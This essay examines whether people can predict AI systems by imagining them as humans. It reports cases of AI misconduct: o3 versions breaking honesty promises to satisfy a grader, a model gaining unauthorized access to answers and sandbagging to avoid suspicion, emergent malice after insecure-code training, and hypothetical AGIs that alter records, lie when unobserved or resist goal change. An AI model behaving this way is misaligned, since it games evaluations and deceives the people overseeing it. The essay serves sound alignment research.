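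Mineault and colleagues thought developers might soon fix the chess app failure. *Humanity's First Exam* cannot show whether they have, because it tests single answers and not long tasks. It does show improvement on easy questions. The share of question groups that met the stricter standard rose from 50% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for its successor, 5.2. An argument for humanlike AGI that depends on language models failing at easy things will probably weaken every year.

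### What users learn from experience

People could learn to predict language models without simulating them, by using them and remembering what went wrong, but only if they notice the failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some users had accepted a confident wrong answer, and others had left.

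Users who gave no sign of a failure may still have noticed it, since most of them wrote only one message and never had occasion to complain. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of 50% of the failures. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible by Potts and Sudhof's definition. The high share of invisible failures means little here, because no user was there to reply to the new answers.

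People may misjudge an AI even after seeing it fail. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people 60 maths problems and asked them to assign each to a person or an AI. People solved 78% of the easy half and 23% of the hard half, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants learned the result after every problem. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems, but many participants inferred from its success on those that it must be better at the easy ones too.

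Participants judged the AI better when it looked less human. Some saw a version that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and 34% of them ended up mistakenly giving it both kinds of problem. Only 15% made that mistake when the AI was presented as a "black box" with no humanlike features. In the black-box group, 73% chose the best policy, compared with 55% of those who saw the humanlike version. People seem more likely to use the wrong model of an AI when it looks human but doesn't work like one.

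The same habit can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, explaining where to install the seat is as useless as listing brands of baby food, but a person might make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw equally useless but more understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but the parents took a strange mistake as a sign of general incompetence, as it might well be in a person.

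### Forecasting what a model will choose

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment on how well people predict a chatbot's choices. In January 2025, 300 Americans worked through nine economic problems with small amounts of real money at stake. They decided, for instance, how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and how many to bet on a gamble that tripled the bet 35% of the time and otherwise lost it. They then read the exact instructions an AI chatbot had received and predicted what it would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for predictions close to GPT-4o's average choice.

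In September, the researchers ran the experiment again with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's average choices instead. The table shows four of the problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. In the guessing game, each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins.

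| Problem | Forecast for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Forecast for people | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 23.9 | 20.1 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 51% | 10% | 56% | 55% |
| Number chosen in the guessing game | 48.6 | 24.1 | 48.5 | 49.3 |

People expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do. He and colleagues measured this with a number that would be 1 if the average forecast matched GPT-4o's choice and 0 if it matched the average choice of the forecasters themselves. In the giving problem, the forecasters gave away 27.3 tokens on average. Their forecast was 17.3 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.4 from their own average, so the number is

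1 − 17.3 / (17.3 + 4.4) = 0.20

This was the highest value for any of the nine problems, and the lowest was 0.08.

People also projected their individual preferences onto the model. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted about 3.5 more tokens from GPT-4o than other forecasters predicted. Generous participants also expected more generosity from GPT-4o in a version of the problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. Across the nine problems, people projected themselves onto GPT-4o almost as strongly as the second group projected themselves onto other people. Participants who used AI more often showed about as much projection, and their forecasts were no more accurate.

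The averages in the table overstate how well people predict other people. If everyone in the second group had given their own choice as their forecast, the average forecast would have been exactly right, even though many individual forecasts would have been badly wrong. A fairer comparison uses the typical (root-mean-square) error of individual forecasts, calculated from the published averages and spreads. In the giving problem, this error was about 31 tokens for forecasts of GPT-4o and 21 for forecasts of people. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was about 49 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for people. People still predicted other people clearly better than they predicted GPT-4o, but the two groups also differed in age and other respects, and He and colleagues advise against making much of the difference between them.

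Forecasts like these can lead people to let an AI make decisions they should make themselves. Kevin He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that improving an AI can leave its users worse off. Someone who knows that a system's choices are very different from hers will not use it. If the system improves somewhat, she may overestimate how similar its choices have become to hers and start using it, even though she would still do better without it.

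GPT-4o is an old model, and it had to answer without reasoning first. A newer model's choices might be closer to what people expect. The experiment also involved small sums of money, and predicting choices about those is very different from predicting whether a system would deceive its developers. But people's tendency to project their own preferences onto a model does not depend on what the model chooses. People with different preferences will make different forecasts of the same system, so they cannot all be right.

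These results are a better argument for humanlike AGI than odd failures are. People already tend to predict AI systems as if they were human, and with GPT-4o this misled them. If a system chose as people do, the same habit would bring their average forecast close to the truth. An engineer forecasting alone would not get the same benefit, because her own preferences may be unusual.

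## Does treating a language model as a humanlike character predict it better?

The people who forecast GPT-4o's choices did badly because they expected it to choose as they would. They might have done better by imagining someone other than themselves. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and its users talk to an assistant character with its own tastes and habits. If users can learn what that character is like, perhaps they can predict it as they would a friend or a character in a novel. The contrast between language models and humanlike AGI would then be much weaker than the six-step argument requires.

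Three researchers at Anthropic make this case in detail. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain how an AI assistant could come to behave like a person:

1. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and much of that text is about people. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.
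2. The model therefore learns to portray a great many personas, including real people, fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction.
3. Developers lay out a conversation as a script for a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines.
4. Further training changes those lines, mainly by refining the model's picture of what kind of character the assistant is.
5. Someone who knows the character's traits can therefore predict much of what the assistant will do.

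Marks and colleagues distinguish the character from the language model that generates its words. They think that saying the language model wants something may be a mistake, but that discussing what Claude, Anthropic's assistant, wants makes as much sense as discussing what David wants. They accept that language models are built and trained very differently from brains. On their account, this difference matters less than the six-step argument assumes, because the model has learned to reproduce what human minds produce.

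Their evidence includes a Claude model running a vending-machine business, which told a customer that it would deliver the products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. There is no obvious reason to train an assistant to do this, but the model could have picked it up from the human writing in its training data.

### From one act to a whole character

The persona selection model includes a rule for predicting the effects of training. When developers train an assistant to give a certain answer to a request, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the assistant to become more like that character in general.

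Their main example comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a language model to write code with security flaws in response to ordinary programming requests. The model also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained only code. This is less surprising under the rule, because somebody who slips flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes the assistant more malicious in other ways.

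The strictest version of this idea treats each training example as evidence about who the assistant is:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that this character would give the answer

The table applies this to one example of flawed code. The new probabilities are calculated from the other numbers, which are invented.

| Character | Old probability | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | New probability | Chance if the user asks for a flaw | New probability if asked |
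|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 90% | 1% | 26% | 90% | 90% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 90% | 9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 90% | 1% |

When nobody asked for the flaw, the probability of a malicious character rises from 1% to 23%. When the user asked for it, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the example is no evidence of which one the assistant is. Experiments have likewise found that training on the same flawed code did not make a model broadly malicious if the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Developers now include such requests in training, a technique called inoculation prompting, to limit its side effects. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

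They think the strict version is somewhat too strong, because training may also teach a model things that no choice among existing characters could explain. But the strict version still shows that the rule makes theory-based predictions, such as that malice goes with sabotage. The user simulates the character afterwards, by imagining having its traits and facing a new request.

### Forecasting or explaining afterwards

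If the model trained on flawed code had stayed friendly, a supporter of the rule could have explained it by saying that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, and that the training had only made the assistant careless. In the table, carelessness is the most likely explanation after the update. If the probability of a malicious character had started at 0.01% instead of 1%, the update would have raised it to only about 0.3%, and researchers might not have noticed the change.

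The rule still predicts that the training will make malice more common, even if it stays rare. But the size of the increase it predicts depends on how often each type of person would write such code, and people can keep arguing about that once they know the result. Another of Marks and colleagues' examples leaves less room for argument. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States had 38 states. Hardly anyone alive today uses those names, so the rule clearly predicts one kind of character.

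Better evidence comes from researchers who used the idea to change a model's behavior. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Tice and colleagues (2026) added more descriptions of AI behaving badly to the text used in the first stage of training for some models, and more descriptions of AI behaving well for others. The finished assistants behaved worse in the first case and better in the second. This experiment could have produced evidence against the persona selection model, because a model might have learned about bad AI systems without becoming more like them.

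Marks and colleagues also make a testable prediction. Developers sometimes want an assistant to keep the deploying company's instructions confidential. They could train it to say that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't disclose them. Both answers keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect that training it to give the untruthful answer would make it more willing to lie about other things.

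Researchers can also look for the characters inside a model. In 2025, Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made broadly malicious. They found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. Because changing the pattern changed the behaviour, the persona explanation is hard to dismiss as a story made up afterwards.

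The persona selection model is much less useful for predicting odd mistakes. Marks and colleagues compare these to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. They suggest that an assistant that miscounts the letters in a word is a humanlike character whose author can't count letters. The explanation is reasonable, but it resembles how defenders of simulation treated failed predictions about people. If humanlike behaviour is attributed to the character and strange behaviour to a fault in its portrayal, very little can count against the theory.

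Marks and colleagues say that their account predicts humanlike intentions, which the model may not be able to carry out, so it is mainly a method for predicting choices. Even if they are right, a user who knows the character perfectly will still be surprised by the model's mistakes. Someone who already knew GPT-4o's choices in the economic problems could describe it as a polite and cautious adviser who had studied game theory. So a fair test would give forecasters a description of the character before they saw its choices, and check whether the description improved their predictions.

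### Is there anyone to imagine being?

Some philosophers would object to this approach even before it was tested. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that people can't take ChatGPT's point of view because it doesn't have one. On the three standard accounts Currie considers, empathy requires responding to another's feelings, understanding what they value in the way they value it, or grasping what they believe. Currie holds that ChatGPT has no feelings, values or beliefs, so people can't empathize with it on any of these accounts.

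Currie illustrates the point about values with Sarah, an environmental activist who has to choose between staying in her coastal town and leaving to study law. To understand Sarah, someone has to see what this particular beach and these neighbours mean to her, not just know that she values community and education. Currie sets a similarly high standard for belief. A parent who really believes that a child's happiness matters more than good marks has to live that way, not merely say so when asked. Currie argues that ChatGPT can give the same answer every time without having any beliefs.

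This objection is not serious for prediction, because the target only has to behave as if it had the beliefs and wants that the predictor imagines. It would be serious if the aim were to care for ChatGPT or to understand what its life is like. Currie accepts that readers can imagine the goals of a character in a novel from the traits the author has given it. A reader can correctly predict that David will write Linda a lukewarm reference even though David doesn't exist.

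In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Murray Shanahan (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, argues that a simple chatbot doesn't literally have beliefs, because it can't check its words against the world and correct them. But it can play the part of someone who has beliefs, so users can explain and predict its behavior in everyday psychological terms without assuming that anyone actually has the feelings it expresses. The difference between playing a part and doing something for real also shrinks once a system can use tools, because an assistant that plays the part of someone sending an email does send it.

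Shanahan adds that a model chooses its words partly at random, so at any moment it is playing a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. This makes prediction harder, because someone who returns to an earlier point and runs the conversation again may meet a different character. Tom could also have reacted differently to the email about the job, but his body, memories and needs would have been the same either way, while a chatbot's character has much less to hold it steady.

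### What may lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They describe two extreme possibilities. In one, the language model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled alien from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The model has its own goals, plays the assistant only because that serves them, and might one day stop. In the other, the model is like an operating system running a simulation that contains the assistant. The simulation has no goals, so any goals in the assistant's behaviour belong to the assistant.

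If the first picture is right, knowing the character is not enough to predict the model, because something else can override the character in the unusual situations where a forecast matters most. If the second is right, the character's psychology explains all of the model's behavior except mistakes in portraying the character. Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, an assistant trained to keep users talking could learn to change its personality whenever a user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted to hold the user's attention, even though none of its characters did.

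Marks and colleagues report two observations that point in different directions. In one, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual user and assistant format. The model continued the text as if the request were part of a programmer's data file, instead of writing a poem. Outside its usual role, it behaved like a system that only predicts text, which counts against the idea that the humanlike character hides an alien mind with steady goals.

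In the other case, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model's next word was "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its further training, the same model had given the two outcomes roughly equal chances in experiments of this kind. The assistant's preferences had affected even the user's side of the conversation. Still, someone who imagined being Claude could have predicted which outcome it would prefer.

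Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to explain most behaviour. Further training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. And adapting a character is easier than inventing a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. Both reasons may weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Programs that learned chess and Go entirely by reinforcement learning became superhuman without human examples or a human character to draw on. Marks and colleagues say the persona selection model did not seem to get worse at predicting assistants during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement.

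### When the grader wants something else

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. These usually lead to the same behaviour, so good performance doesn't show which one the model learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

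The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. They trained one copy of a model on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Then they gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The first copy should have kept the promise more often than the second if the model followed its developers, and less often if it followed its grader.

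They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single training run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions followed the grader more than the leadership, and this preference was much stronger in the later one. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, training made the models increasingly side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their leanings changed comparatively little when the documents set any two of those three against each other.

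Someone who had watched the later version keep its promises while it believed that the grader valued honesty would have thought it was honest, and so would have predicted the wrong choice in the case that mattered. But pleasing a grader can be humanlike too, since many students write what the examiner likes. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A person could have predicted this by imagining themselves cheating in an exam.

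So the o3 results count against predicting a model from the character its developers intended or its users see. They count less clearly against predicting it from some humanlike character, because the right one might be an ambitious student who has learned how the grading works. A forecaster who chose that character would do better, provided she knew what the model believed about its grader. In one example from o3's training, however, a model added unrelated code because a hidden grading file checked for it. A student would do this only if she had no reason left to write the program except the grade.

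Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released had been through further training. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This may be because some training is too narrow to produce it. A habit that helps with one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader will accept can earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at the start.

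### Predicting a model from its training

A forecaster could also predict a model's behavior from what its training rewarded, instead of treating it as a character. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoning that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. They tested this with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones.

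This was a real forecast, because the researchers inferred the weakness from the training before they tested for it. Simulation would have been a poor way to find it, because a person who imagined shifting letters one by one would have expected unlikely messages to need a little more care, but not to cause so many more errors.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, which should help with a task like this. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. It also tended to reason for longer when the answer was unlikely. Newer models may have improved further, but they tend to give the textbook answer to an altered riddle, which looks like the same weakness with unlikely answers.

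McCoy's method predicts failures. To predict choices in the same way, a forecaster needs to know what reinforcement learning favours. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics, treating a model's behaviours like variants of a gene that spread or die out. Let π be the share of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, and let g be how much better those attempts score than the rest. The report's formula for how quickly the behaviour spreads is

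dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

where L is the logarithm of the behaviour's odds, π/(1 − π), and κη is a constant for the method of training. The factor g is there because better-scoring attempts become more likely. The factor π(1 − π) is there because training can only compare attempts that occur. If the advantage g is the same, the odds of a behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts grow about nine times as fast, in proportion, as those of one that appears in 1%.

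The report compares predictions with results across 318 training runs. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning helped predict how common it was afterwards, which fits Marks and colleagues' view that much of the character exists before that training begins. But some behaviours became far more or less common during training, and adding each behaviour's advantage under the reward function made the predictions more accurate.

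A trait can spread even if nobody meant to reward it. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers sound confident, that 75% of those are correct, and that only 50% of the hesitant ones are. Suppose too that a round of training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8, before rescaling the total to 100%. The confident answers grow by an average factor of 1.1 and the hesitant ones by 1.0, so the confident share rises to

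0.4 × 1.1 / (0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 1.0) ≈ 42.3%

The training rewarded only correctness, but confidence spread with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in language models. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They hope developers will use it to find and remove the cause when an unwanted trait spreads.

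Forecasts based on a model's character can differ from forecasts based on its training. Someone who thinks of a model as a person might expect it to become more arrogant as it becomes more confident, because the two traits often go together in people. Under the Price equation, arrogance would be expected to spread only if arrogant answers had also scored well. The model trained on flawed code is evidence for treating models as people. Its training examples expressed no wish to harm anyone, so counting the traits in them would not have warned a forecaster about what the model later said. The later version of o3 supports forecasting from training instead, because its behaviour depended so heavily on what it expected to be rewarded.

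Betley, whose team discovered the effect of the flawed code, now wants researchers to describe language models in terms closer to how training works. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests talking about the computations that influence a model's actions and how they gain or lose influence during training. This could help people who have the training records predict a model better. Most users know the assistant only from talking to it, so they will probably keep imagining a character.

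## What if the AGI has a humanlike brain but different drives or a different upbringing?

A language model learns from human writing, so even a badly trained one tends to resemble some kind of person. A brain-like AGI would not start out trained on that writing, and programmers could give it a reward function very different from human drives.

Suppose they rewarded the AGI that runs the small company only for profit. It would learn a lot about people, because customers and staff affect profit. It might even become better than Maya at predicting when Tom wants to be left alone. But nothing in its reward function would make it care how Tom felt, except when his feelings affected profit.

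Byrnes expects this kind of indifference unless programmers find a way to prevent it. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. An AI that could start and run innovative companies for years would need a way to find actions that work. It could imitate people, which is how he thinks language models get most of their abilities, or it could search for actions that bring about what it wants. A brain-like AGI would search, and it would rule out lying or hurting people only if it had some desire that counted against doing so. People also search for plans, but evolution gave them social drives. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent for a machine.

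One reader objected that a system that begins by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it learns to plan. That might be true of a language model, but a brain-like AGI would not begin by imitating people. Programmers would still have good reasons to want a kinder AGI, so how likely the default is depends partly on whether they work out how to build one.

### The easy argument and the hard one

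Byrnes hopes that programmers could give an AGI some of the drives behind human kindness. He distinguishes two arguments that such an AGI would behave well.

The easy argument assumes that the AGI lies within the human range in every respect. Whatever is true of people in general is then true of the AGI, so anyone can learn what to expect from it by observing people. They don't have to understand how drives produce values, just as a nurse can know that aspirin relieves headaches without knowing why.

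The hard argument has more steps:

1. Researchers work out how innate social drives combine with life experience to produce human moral intuitions.
2. They use this theory to identify which features of the drives and the experience matter, and what effect each one has.
3. They design an AGI with a combination of drives and experience that should give it the character they want.

Byrnes says the first step would need a whole textbook that nobody has written. He still thinks only the hard argument will be available, because a real AGI would fall outside the human range in several ways:

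- **Copying errors.** Researchers are unlikely to work out all the brain circuits behind human social drives. He suggests that a realistic hope is to understand the 20% of them that produce 80% of social behaviour.
- **Deliberate changes.** Programmers would probably leave out rage and the lust for power, and they might make compassion stronger than it is in any person. Byrnes thinks that compassion and spite can be separated, but that other good and bad drives may be impossible to pull apart.
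- **Life experience.** The AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community.
- **Intelligence.** It might have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people, and he would hesitate to extend any such link to a machine like this.

A single difference is enough to defeat the easy argument, even if it looks like an improvement. An AGI that never felt rage might also fail to object when somebody cheated its staff. Some differences may well not matter, and an AGI with an enormous memory might still react to an insult as a person would. But a defender of the easy argument would need a reason to think that memory doesn't affect how an agent reacts to insults, and that reason would be a small part of the hard argument.

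This is a problem for the six-step case for a humanlike AGI, because simulation depends on something like the easy argument. The hard argument is theory-based prediction, so researchers who had completed it would know what the AGI was likely to value without having to imagine being it.

### Kindness without shame

Byrnes has proposed some of what the missing textbook might contain. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes Sympathy Reward, which makes people feel pleasure when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and displeasure when that person seems to suffer. A thought alone can trigger it, so a friend's bad news hurts even if the friend is abroad.

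Approval Reward is a similar response that people have to someone who is paying attention to them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of talking to Zoe and feeling good if she seems pleased with him or bad if she seems displeased. People also respond this way to someone they only imagine, which is why they can feel proud or ashamed when alone. Byrnes thinks the response probably occurs thousands of times a day.

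The theory is speculative. It relies on groups of cells deep in the brain that nobody has yet identified in people, although *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* cites rodent studies in which cells in the same region control social reactions. But the two rewards help show what would happen if a mind had only one of them.

Suppose the founder of the small company is retiring and asks the AGI that manages it whether a mistake of hers lost them their biggest customer. It did, but the truth can't help her now, and only the AGI has read the records. The table uses invented numbers to show how attractive three responses might be to the AGI under each reward.

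| Response | Sympathy | Approval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gently tell her that it was her mistake | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Tell her that it wasn't | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| Tell her that it wasn't, and alter the records | +3 | −9 | −6 |

An AGI with both rewards tells her the truth, but only by a small margin. If the people it admired valued kindness above candour, the −4 might be −2, and it would tell a white lie, as many people would. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward alters the records, because this also protects the founder from discovering the truth later. It feels no temptation or guilt, because it has no motive against altering them.

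Maya has watched this second AGI comfort anxious staff, so she predicts its answer by imagining that she is equally kind and has to answer the founder. She feels uneasy about deceiving someone who trusts her, so she predicts that the AGI will tell the truth or, at worst, a white lie. It doesn't occur to her that it might alter the records. She is right that the AGI is kind, but she has also unintentionally attributed her own shame to it, because she used her own mind to run the simulation.

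Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward alone could have much worse results in a powerful AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, because that would give them the most pleasure. People also feel some pull towards making others happy against their will, for example by slipping antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. He thinks Approval Reward usually stops them.

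### When nobody will know

Programmers might try to make an AGI honest by penalising its lies. But they can penalise only the lies they catch, and Byrnes warns that "it's bad to lie" would then become "it's bad to get caught lying." Suppose that a lie gains the AGI g points, that being caught costs it L points, and that the chance of being caught is p. An AGI that cares only about its score will lie whenever

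g > pL

Suppose a lie gains one point and being caught loses 20. An AGI without Approval Reward will lie whenever the chance of being caught is below 5%. Someone with Approval Reward also loses c points to shame, whether or not anyone finds out, so she lies only if g > pL + c, where g is the gain from lying, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss if caught. If c is 3, she won't tell this lie even when she is certain to get away with it. It is less clear that shame would restrain an AGI far more powerful than the people around it.

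Byrnes illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). An all-powerful being offers him a button that will put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, and he presses it. The offer gets worse each day, until pressing the button would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would know. An AGI that had repeatedly gained by breaking rules without being caught would have learned to accept offers like these.

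He refuses because thinking about the aliens' suffering hurts him immediately. Byrnes suggests that the brain adjusts its sense of who deserves compassion mainly when other people are physically present, and keeps using that sense without adjusting it when they are absent. This would keep him from gradually learning to ignore the feeling, even though nothing bad happens to him when strangers suffer far away. An AGI without this arrangement could start out scrupulous and slowly stop being so. Somebody who simulated it would probably miss the change, because her own compassion would have stayed the same.

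### Where human intuitions fail

Byrnes's six reasons are six human intuitions that he traces to Approval Reward. Each would lead people to mispredict an AGI that lacked it.

| What people tend to expect | What an AGI without Approval Reward would do, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|
| Agents accept that their goals will change over the years | Protect its current goals, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it has stopped wanting |
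| Reflection helps agents to overcome their urges | Use reflection to get more of what it already wants |
| A helper stops if the people being helped dislike the help | Carry on, unless their dislike gets in the way of its goal |
| Agents rarely take strange or unpopular steps towards a distant goal | Take any step that is worth the cost |
| Most agents follow and enforce social norms willingly | Follow a norm while that pays |
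| Treating people like machinery is abnormal | Treat people like any other mechanism it can use |

The fourth intuition, perhaps the easiest to overlook, is that people pursuing a long-term goal usually get some immediate reward from it too. Byrnes thinks that someone saving for a car, who seems to accept discomfort now for a benefit later, is usually also enjoying her pride in the plan, and perhaps her friends' admiration. People are so used to this that they become suspicious when they can't find an immediate reward. If a man says he took a highly paid job to give the money to charity, many assume he really wants the money or the status.

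Suppose the AGI spends two years doing tedious favours for a supplier because it wants control of the supplier's warehouse in the third year. A manager who imagined doing the same work would feel bored and see nothing in it for herself. She might wrongly conclude that the AGI had no hidden motive, not realising that it didn't need the work itself to be rewarding.

The right-hand column describes an extreme case, and Byrnes says he is not claiming that future AI will definitely lack Approval Reward. His predictions also show that an AGI can be broadly predictable even if it is hard to simulate. He derived them from a simple theory of an agent that plans to get what it wants. Someone who knew what the AGI wanted could make similar predictions, although they might not foresee details such as the warehouse.

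### People who lack a common emotion

Psychopathy offers a partial test of these ideas in people. *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* describes it as a group of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, and impulsive and often criminal behaviour. Byrnes suspects that many people with these traits have very weak Sympathy and Approval Reward. If so, they have a human architecture and a human upbringing but lack some of the usual drives.

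*General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices* reports an experiment in which students watched short videos of strangers talking and rated how psychopathic each one seemed. Their ratings partly matched the strangers' self-descriptions, but only when the students could hear what was being said. More trusting students were less accurate about strangers with stronger psychopathic traits.

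Trusting students may have projected their own good intentions onto the strangers, or they may have rated everyone more kindly. The strangers were ordinary students who scored higher or lower on a questionnaire, and presumably few of them lacked compassion altogether. The experiment also tested whether people could recognise a trait, not whether they could predict what someone with that trait would do.

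Parole boards have to predict what people will do. Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson studied 310 men in Canadian prisons and reported in 2009 that the psychopaths were about two and a half times as likely to be granted early release, although they did worse once they were out. This evidence is more worrying because the boards had experience and access to the men's records. But it doesn't show that board members were simulating the prisoners, because a man who convincingly fakes remorse would also mislead someone who relied on the general belief that remorseful people reoffend less.

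People may be able to simulate someone with these traits if they know about them. Clearer Thinking suggests imagining life as a game like *Grand Theft Auto*, in which players carry out often illegal missions in a fairly realistic city. A player who steals a car in the game feels little guilt, because nobody is really hurt. A predictor can imagine a situation that doesn't arouse her compassion instead of trying to suppress it. Whether this improves predictions is an open question. It also requires her to know which emotion is missing, and nobody told the students which strangers might have these traits.

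An AGI could be harder to predict than a psychopath. A psychopath still gets hungry, tired and bored, and he grew up among people, so many of a predictor's own reactions also apply to him. People have also learned from centuries of stories to watch for charming liars, but they would have no such stories about an AGI that was sincerely kind and felt no shame.

### An unfamiliar childhood

Raising an AGI in a loving family may not make up for the wrong drives. Byrnes points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that in many of the stories someone loses a limb. Yudkowsky similarly argues that children respond to kind but firm parents because evolution built that response into them, and that an AGI would respond the same way only if its programmers had built it in too.

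Jilk and colleagues favoured raising a brain-like AGI much like a child, but wanted developers to install human social drives first. Byrnes thinks that raising an AGI with those drives in a loving family would probably work, though he doubts that the family is necessary. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its upbringing ended. Byrnes compares it to children who behave as their parents wish until they move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better.

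He does think childhood has some effect, however. People who grow up in very different cultures disagree about what makes a good life, and severe neglect can do lasting damage. An AGI might also be able to edit its own code, so it could make a childhood desire permanent before experience could change it.

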